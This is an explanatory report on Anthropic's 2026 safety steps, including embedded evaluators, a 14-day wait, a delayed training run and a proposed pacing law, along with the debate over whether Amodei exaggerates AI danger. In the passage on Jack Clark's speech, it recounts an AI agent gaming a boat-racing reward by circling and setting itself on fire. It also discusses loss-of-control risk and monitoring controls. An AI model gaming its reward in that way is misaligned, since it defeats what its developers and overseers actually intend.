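Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation is Accenture, a consulting firm. Under a partnership announced on 18 September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess their alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

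METR's arrangement is further along. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six-person team has company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

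Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. But Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of the categories.

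#### What METR found

The first results came on 5 November. METR had placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

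METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could well be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

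Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, since publishing methods for faster AI research would work against pacing. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered.

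The access still revealed how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI research speed-up was to a factor of two, which the public would not otherwise have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August said only that the speed-up was less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic had thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was incomplete but not false.

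Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a doubled pace of progress as its threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Constantin reported that by the time of Amodei's second essay, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under the rewritten policy, meeting the threshold doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down, so any slowing had to come from a new decision or a new law.

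### Five principles for a law

Amodei asked for such a law on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five principles, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of them at length:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
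- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies have to give them roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
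- **Pacing.** The government slows the growth of capabilities themselves.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two ways the government could control how fast AI capabilities advance. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training or deploying models past certain thresholds until safety and security had improved to match. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

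Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would rather limit computing power. Amodei's preferred method requires someone to judge whether a company's safety work is good enough, and Anthropic's own policy has shown how hard such judgements are. A limit on computing power is cruder but easier to check. It also slows a careful company as much as a careless one, which is presumably why Amodei likes it less.

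The speed limit is an attempt to restrict how companies use AI to develop AI, a practice they already depend on. Anthropic has for years used AI to filter data and speed up calculations on its chips, and Amodei sees no danger in that. But he thinks any company would be unwise to attempt what he calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding. A waiting period gives people some time to study each new model before it starts work on the next, without requiring anyone to decide how much automation is too much.

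Amodei also wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. Both positions are firmer than Anthropic's seemed in October, when its leaked draft bill would have overridden parts of state law.

Congress may be more receptive than before. Johnson notes that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if Democrats won a majority, which they did in November.

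### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced steps it was taking without waiting for Congress. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei described this as an experiment and a "first small step". He said the wait might get longer. Fourteen days is at most a quarter of the wait he wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

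Public release dates give a rough idea of the size of such a wait. METR (2026) published its tests of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, around the time of the model's release. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, 153 days later. The share of that interval that a wait takes up is

share = length of wait ÷ interval between models.

| Wait | Share of 153 days | Share if another frontier model had come halfway between |
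| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 9% | 18% |
| 60 days | 39% | 78% |
| 90 days | 59% | 118% |

The last column matters if AI research keeps accelerating. With a new frontier model every 76 or 77 days, a 90-day wait would prevent Anthropic from ever using its newest model for this research, because a successor would arrive first. With a 14-day wait, it could use its newest model more than four-fifths of the time.

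The 14-day wait begins when training ends, though, which can be long before release. Anthropic had its first Mythos models about four months before it released any of them generally. The wait could easily be over before the public knows that a model exists, so only insiders or embedded evaluators could confirm that Anthropic had kept to it.

A wait that fills 9% of the interval slows research by less than 9%, because staff carry on with the previous model. In a forecasting model from Lifland's group, a 14-day wait at every step would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain, but he thinks even the short wait is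 worthwhile, partly as practice.

### The delayed training run

Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. He wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

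He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates a far smaller safety benefit. In his group's model, the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

Both could be right, since they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from the new model and perhaps its place among competitors. But its researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and start in January with better ones, which recovers much of the lost progress. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept losses, but it does rather little to slow AI development.

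Investors didn't seem very worried about the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). They had dipped below the $83 offer price a week earlier. One day's trading is hard to interpret, especially since rumours that Anthropic had used AI to defeat encryption had circulated all weekend. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown.

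### Moving staff and fixing security

In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. Most came from pretraining, reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) and inference (running finished models). Anthropic is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

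This may be the most important of the voluntary steps. Skilled researchers are scarce, so each one who moves slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work. How much it matters depends on what share of those teams is moving, which Anthropic hasn't said, and on whether it hires replacements.

Amodei also wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. It could reflect a thorough search, poor security to begin with, or both.

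### What the release pause covers

Anthropic's release pause and its training delay are separate decisions, but some news coverage confused them. Johnson, for example, reported that Anthropic had delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hasn't begun to pretrain, so there is nothing to release yet. The pause applies to the "general release of new frontier models", which Amodei said the company had "recently" stopped until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said this had pushed back some launches.

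Amodei gave no start date for the pause, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public only three weeks before his announcement. The pause most likely began after 9 November and covers whatever model was due next. Anthropic's current models, including Fable 5.2, stay available. Rojas (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay doesn't affect their availability either. Amodei mentioned only general release, so Anthropic may still be able to share a new model with selected partners, as it did with Mythos in the spring.

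The pause has no fixed length. It ends when Anthropic decides its classifiers meet the standard that more capable models require, and Amodei didn't say how anyone else would know they had met it.

A pause in releases also does little by itself to slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. Amodei mentioned a more relevant decision, which was to delay the full internal use of one frontier model while Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He didn't name the model or say how long the delay lasted.

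### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, thinks Amodei is the wrong person to design any part of the plan. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In September he pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Anthropic was then winning the race, and Karpf thought every part of the plan would benefit it. He expected the company to revise any proposal that got in its way.

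The listing went ahead two months later. It gave the company shareholders who expect growth, just as Amodei was asking for less growth. This doesn't prove that he is insincere, since someone who believes Anthropic must stay at the frontier to do any good would also want the money.

Karpf makes a more specific case against embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also asks who will pay them. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company.

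METR's first assessment addresses some of this. METR's staff took no money from Anthropic, publicised the redactions and disagreed with the company about a threshold. Karpf's worry applies more to Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and is now Anthropic's partner in a billion-dollar programme.

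Karpf overstates his case in saying Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The first essay called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and the second proposed letting governments block a company's internal training runs. In June, Anthropic had also proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December for a further proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. But Karpf is right that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and until a law requires evaluators, Anthropic can withdraw that invitation.

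### The antitrust suit

Competition law is an obstacle to the second of Amodei's three steps. On 18 September, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

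The subscribers have a reasonable theory of harm. If rival companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money. But the suit would presumably need evidence of such an agreement, and supporting a policy in public isn't an agreement to carry it out. Amodei's November measures mostly avoid the problem. Anthropic adopted its own delays alone, and a rule that Congress imposed on everyone wouldn't be a private deal between competitors. The suit is a bigger threat to agreements between companies, such as a direct promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to wait for each other.

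### China and the length of the lead

Slowing down could also let China catch up, which Amodei wants to prevent. Anthropic argues in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

Amodei says the American lead in models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every American company delayed together, a six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead. If Anthropic delayed alone, the lead would hardly change, because OpenAI and Google would carry on. The objection about China therefore applies much less to Anthropic's voluntary steps than to the law it wants.

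On the law, Amodei answers that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills in Congress meant to slow China, including one on chip security. Mowshowitz agrees with him on all of this.

Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead is nearly that long, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei also wants talks with China, but says little about them in the second essay.

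### Is it enough?

Most of the critics who share Amodei's fears welcomed the direction but thought the steps were too small. In September, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver needed to stop, and took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the 50 to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months.

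Mowshowitz doubts there is much time left to phase anything in. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. If he is right that alignment takes more than a careful operation, a few more weeks of care won't solve it.

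Amodei's best reply is that these are first steps, which one company took alone in a close race, and that he is asking Congress for waits several times as long. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's conduct, but he said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds a few weeks, and even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add less than half a year.

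## How has Amodei answered those who say he exaggerates the danger?

Many of Amodei's other critics think he worries too much or warns of danger for the wrong reasons. They make four charges: that the danger isn't real, that his warnings are marketing, that they are a bid for regulatory capture (rules that serve Anthropic and burden its competitors), and that frightening people is itself harmful. An answer to one charge may not answer the others, since a company can exploit a real danger and a sincere person can be wrong.

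Three critics have made these charges most forcefully. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and then founded AMI Labs. David Sacks is a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's "AI czar". All three have interests of their own, as Amodei does in Anthropic's revenue, but that doesn't make any of the four wrong. Amodei wants to stop Nvidia's best chips from reaching China, and AMI Labs is working on an alternative to the language models that Anthropic sells.

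### The "doomer" label

"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei said on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast on 30 July 2025, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could cure about half the time. Within three or four years, the cure rate had risen to roughly 95%. Amodei said this was why he understood the urgency of AI's benefits, and that people who cheered for acceleration on social media had no moral credibility when they called him a doomer.

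The story explains why he wants the technology, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous the technology is. He was more persuasive when he said what would prove him wrong or change his mind. He put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20–25%, and said his warnings would then look "totally silly". He also said that if models got a few years ahead while alignment methods did not improve, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". He was angry at people who said he wanted to slow things down, and fourteen months later he called for a slowdown himself. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because he had already named a condition under which he would support one.

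Amodei is also harsh about people more pessimistic than he is. In the same interview he called the arguments that nobody can build AI safely "gobbledygook". In his January 2026 essay, he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He criticised sensationalist voices in 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had provoked a backlash and left the issue politically polarised. He wanted warnings sober enough to survive changes in political fashion.

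This places him between two camps, which makes his position easier to defend, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that it is right.

### Is the danger real?

LeCun denies the danger most plainly. In 2025 he wrote on Threads that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", according to The Decoder. He explained why in a 2026 Handelsblatt interview, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and because he doesn't consider them intelligent, he said, "I don't see them as dangerous."

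The last step is weak even if he is right about intelligence. A program that finds flaws in a bank's software is dangerous in the wrong hands, whether or not it counts as intelligent. Amodei's best evidence is of this kind. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had shown "beyond doubt" that AI models were now tools of strategic consequence. He told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in an interview that month that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

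"Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," LeCun wrote on X, according to TelecomLive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was responding to a security company, Aisle, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis as Anthropic's Mythos. If Aisle was right, Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested, but the danger was more widespread, because attackers wouldn't need Mythos.

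The evidence from Mythos shows that models can help people attack computers, so Amodei has rebutted the claim that these systems pose no danger at all. That evidence leaves open whether AI could kill millions of people or escape human control. For those larger claims, he relies on the trend in capabilities and on experiments in which models misbehaved.

#### Huang's argument about jobs

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he "pretty much disagree[d] with almost everything" Amodei said. He was answering a question about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). By spring 2026 he was calling it "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of an existential threat, the destruction of democracy or the loss of half of entry-level jobs. He said that some chief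 executives acquire "a God complex", but did not name any (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*).

He makes a serious argument about jobs. He says that writing code is only a task, while a software engineer's purpose is to solve problems, of which there are an enormous number. He also argues that companies that use AI grow faster and then hire more people. Figures from the hiring site Indeed showed rising demand for software engineers.

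Amodei's answer, in the interview with Chang, was that productivity gains come first and replacement comes later. If AI does 90% of a job, a worker becomes ten times as productive by concentrating on the other 10%, but this stops working as AI's share approaches 100%. Put together, the two arguments say that the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

growth in demand × (1 − share of the work that AI does).

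If AI does 90% of the work, demand has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed. Huang said the world needs a trillion lines of code, not a billion. Taken literally, that thousandfold increase would protect engineers until AI does 99.9% of their work. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how close AI will get to doing all of the work, and how soon. Rising demand for engineers in 2026 is consistent with both views, because Amodei also expects a period in which AI makes workers more valuable.

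Amodei said he was "truly uncertain" about the long run. He also complained that people cut his original warning to a three-second clip, leaving out the uncertainty and the remedies. The complaint about the clips is fair, but he chose a striking number and could have expected people to remember it.

### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power. "Don't listen to CEOs," LeCun told Axios in May 2026, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, according to Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026). Reviewing Amodei's January essay, Quartz said the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", since Anthropic had updated Claude the same day. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, because a company that constantly updates its products will publish most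 of its essays near an update.

Security specialists had a better example in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a cyberattack. The Stack quoted a consultant who complained that the report gave defenders none of the technical traces they would need to recognise the attackers, and called it "90% Flex 10% Value". A company that only wanted to help defenders would presumably have published more of those details, though it might have had security reasons to withhold some.

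Amodei mostly answers this charge by pointing to how his warnings have hurt him. In July 2025 he said that up to $20 trillion of capital was behind accelerating AI as fast as possible, while Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and that his peers attacked him every time he spoke up. In the June 2026 interview he said that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as writing in August that honesty was "the right thing on the merits".

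The costs are some evidence that Amodei means what he says. Beyond that, he is asking people to accept his sincerity. LeCun wrote on Threads that Amodei was either dishonest or corrupt, or had a "huge superiority complex" and was fooling himself. Showing that he is sincere would answer only the first accusation.

#### How belief and profit can coexist

Amodei's motives are hard to read because, by his own account, he looked for a business model that fit Anthropic's values. He told Chang that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will end up betraying the values or becoming irrelevant. He chose to sell to businesses, which care about trust and long relationships, rather than to the consumer market, where companies have reason to maximise the time people spend on a product.

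Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Anthropic's reputation for safety was helping it win large customers by December 2025. One reason, according to Fortune (2026), is that many of Anthropic's measures against catastrophe also make its models more reliable and easier to control, which most businesses want. Fortune also called Amodei's January essay a "novella-length marketing message" as well as an impassioned call to action.

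A founder who believes in the danger and a cynic who sees a market for caution would therefore do many of the same things, such as publishing safety research, warning the public and selling reliability to banks. They would behave differently only when caution loses money and brings no later benefit. Such cases are rare, and the best example so far is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

Commercial interest can also affect which beliefs people express. Ma pointed out that Amodei had toned down his warning about jobs as Anthropic approached its share sale, and had described AI as a multiplier of output. Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a similar change, Ma added. Amodei told Chang in June that he was about as concerned as before. If he did soften his message for investors, this counts against the simplest version of the marketing charge, that fear sells, but it also reflects poorly on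 his candour.

### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

The best-known dispute over regulatory capture began with a speech by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) published it on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he said, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

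Clark spent much of the speech on his own fear. In 2016 he and Amodei had described an AI agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent stopped racing and drove in circles, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, because that scored more points than finishing. Clark thought language models had the same problem, since developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. He also saw that Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often behaved as though it knew it was an AI system, and that AI systems were starting to write parts of their successors.

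His policy advice was modest by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public's worries, and the public to force them to disclose more, such as data on employment, mental health and misaligned behaviour. But he also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". In context, he was predicting a crisis and saying that governments should have transparency rules ready when it came, though someone who already suspected Anthropic of using fear to get regulation could read it as an admission.

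Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

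Amodei answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Much of the statement was political reassurance. He praised the vice president's comments on AI, listed Anthropic's government contracts and denied that Claude was politically biased. In *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, 404 Media mocked him for having to say such things. But he also gave specific answers to the accusation itself, saying that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers and no reason to damage them, and that the California law it supported exempted small companies.

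Others have made the same charge. According to Fortune, LeCun told a senator who was alarmed by the November 2025 cyberattack report, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." In January 2026 Huang said on the No Priors podcast that no company should ask governments for more regulation, and that the intentions of those who did were "clearly deeply conflicted," according to Slashdot.

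### Who would pay for the laws Anthropic wanted?

Capture is easier to test than marketing, because laws are public and each one puts its costs on someone.

| Measure | What Anthropic did | Who would bear the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Took an ambivalent position, and objected that the threshold for exempting smaller companies was too low | Developers above that threshold, including Anthropic |
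| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed it | Any developer that a state chose to regulate, large or small |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Supported it and proposed an early version of its exemption | Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic |
| Testing of frontier models, June 2026 | Published its own legislative proposal | Developers of models above a computing threshold, including Anthropic and any rival that catches up |

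#### The two California bills

SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill and later said he had "mixed feelings" about it. He worried that lawmakers would write rigid rules before anyone knew what form the dangers would take. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort. A company seeking regulatory capture would have had little reason to hesitate over such a bill, or to ask that more of its smaller competitors be exempt.

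SB 53 required only the largest developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, to publish their safety protocols, so Sacks's claim about startups does not hold for this law. Amodei said in his October statement that Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times that threshold.

A subtler version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Compliance has some fixed costs, and these weigh less on a larger company:

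burden = fixed cost ÷ revenue.

If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and about 0.14% for Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic had also published its safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring others to do so cost it very little. But few companies were just over the threshold, and publishing a protocol is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Because compliance costs so little, SB 53 is poor evidence of regulatory capture and also weak evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice by supporting it.

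#### The ban on state laws

Sacks had a stronger case about state laws. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, writing that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Without the ban, developers might have to follow different rules in many states, which is easier for large companies because they can afford more lawyers. Anthropic later supported laws in New York and Illinois as well as California.

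Amodei answered that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, and that the ban would have blocked state rules without replacing them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so it is very unlikely that one company was "principally responsible" for its removal.

#### The June 2026 proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

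The charge of regulatory capture is strongest here. The threshold protects companies only while they are small. A challenger would cross it about when it began to threaten Anthropic, and would then have to pay for tests and security out of much lower revenue than Anthropic's. A delay also hurts a newcomer with one product more than a company that can keep selling its existing models.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's safety rules would entrench Anthropic, and compared such regulatory capture to drug companies writing approval rules too costly for makers of generic drugs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter defending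 open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He wrote that a ban would shield American companies from competition without stopping criminals or the Chinese army. He wanted the same tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

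The same rule would apply to everyone, but developers of open-weight models would find it harder to meet. As Amodei said, it is very difficult to apply guardrails to an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw one after release. A closed company could pass a test by adding filters that an open developer cannot enforce. If open models are more dangerous, that is a reason for the rule to burden them more. Anthropic would still benefit, even if, as Amodei says, protection from competition "has never been my goal."

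Amodei's principles and Anthropic's competitive interest coincide most closely on export controls. The controls cost Nvidia sales and deprive Chinese developers of chips, while Anthropic loses little directly and gains some protection from Chinese competitors. Amodei's reasons for supporting them concern national security, and he has accepted a related cost by refusing Chinese-controlled customers.

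#### Amodei's fullest reply

The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Baker later thanked someone on X for "setting the record straight", but said people believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

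In a post on X on 15 August, Amodei rejected the idea that AI must either be concentrated through regulation or distributed widely. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". It favoured stricter tests for the best models than for less capable ones. He also argued that AI concentrates power regardless of regulation, because the strongest models need so much computing power. In his view, open weights mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips.

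Sacks still objected, writing that a regulator would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn thought this was a false choice, because San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face many rules, which large chains can handle more easily. The comparison only partly helps Amodei, since opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars and restaurants don't have to pass a government test before changing their menus.

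Amodei has answered the charge that his proposals are designed to crush startups, but he hasn't fully addressed the concern about their effect on companies close behind the leaders, or on open-weight developers whose models become good enough to need testing.

### When the government acted against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only that week. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

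Security specialists objected to the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, helped organise a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director. The signatories pointed out that people could get the abilities in question from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other models and Chinese models, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They also noted that Fable's guardrails were so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a discovered flaw into a fully automated attack. He told Tech Policy Press that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, but not "the unbeatable cyber God" that people made it out to be.

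Even LeCun opposed the order. Speaking in Paris, he compared it to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie.

The order hurt Anthropic and its customers, while OpenAI could keep selling a model with some of the same abilities. Anthropic had evidently not captured its regulators, though this is weaker evidence that it never tried. Anthropic's publicity about Mythos may have made the order easier to justify.

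Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only for four named risks, in light of an independent assessment, and with protection against political favouritism. The government could issue the export-control order without any of these safeguards, so his critics can reasonably doubt that they would survive in practice. He can reply that because the government used its power without them, a law that included them would be an improvement.

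### Does fear itself do harm?

Even honest warnings can hurt people, and some critics say warnings about AI do. In 2026, Huang gave the example of students who avoid software engineering because they expect AI to take the jobs, when the country may need more engineers than ever. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that LeCun called such warnings "extremely destructive" and said they were making high-school students depressed. Baker blamed Amodei for feeding the hostility behind local opposition to data centres.

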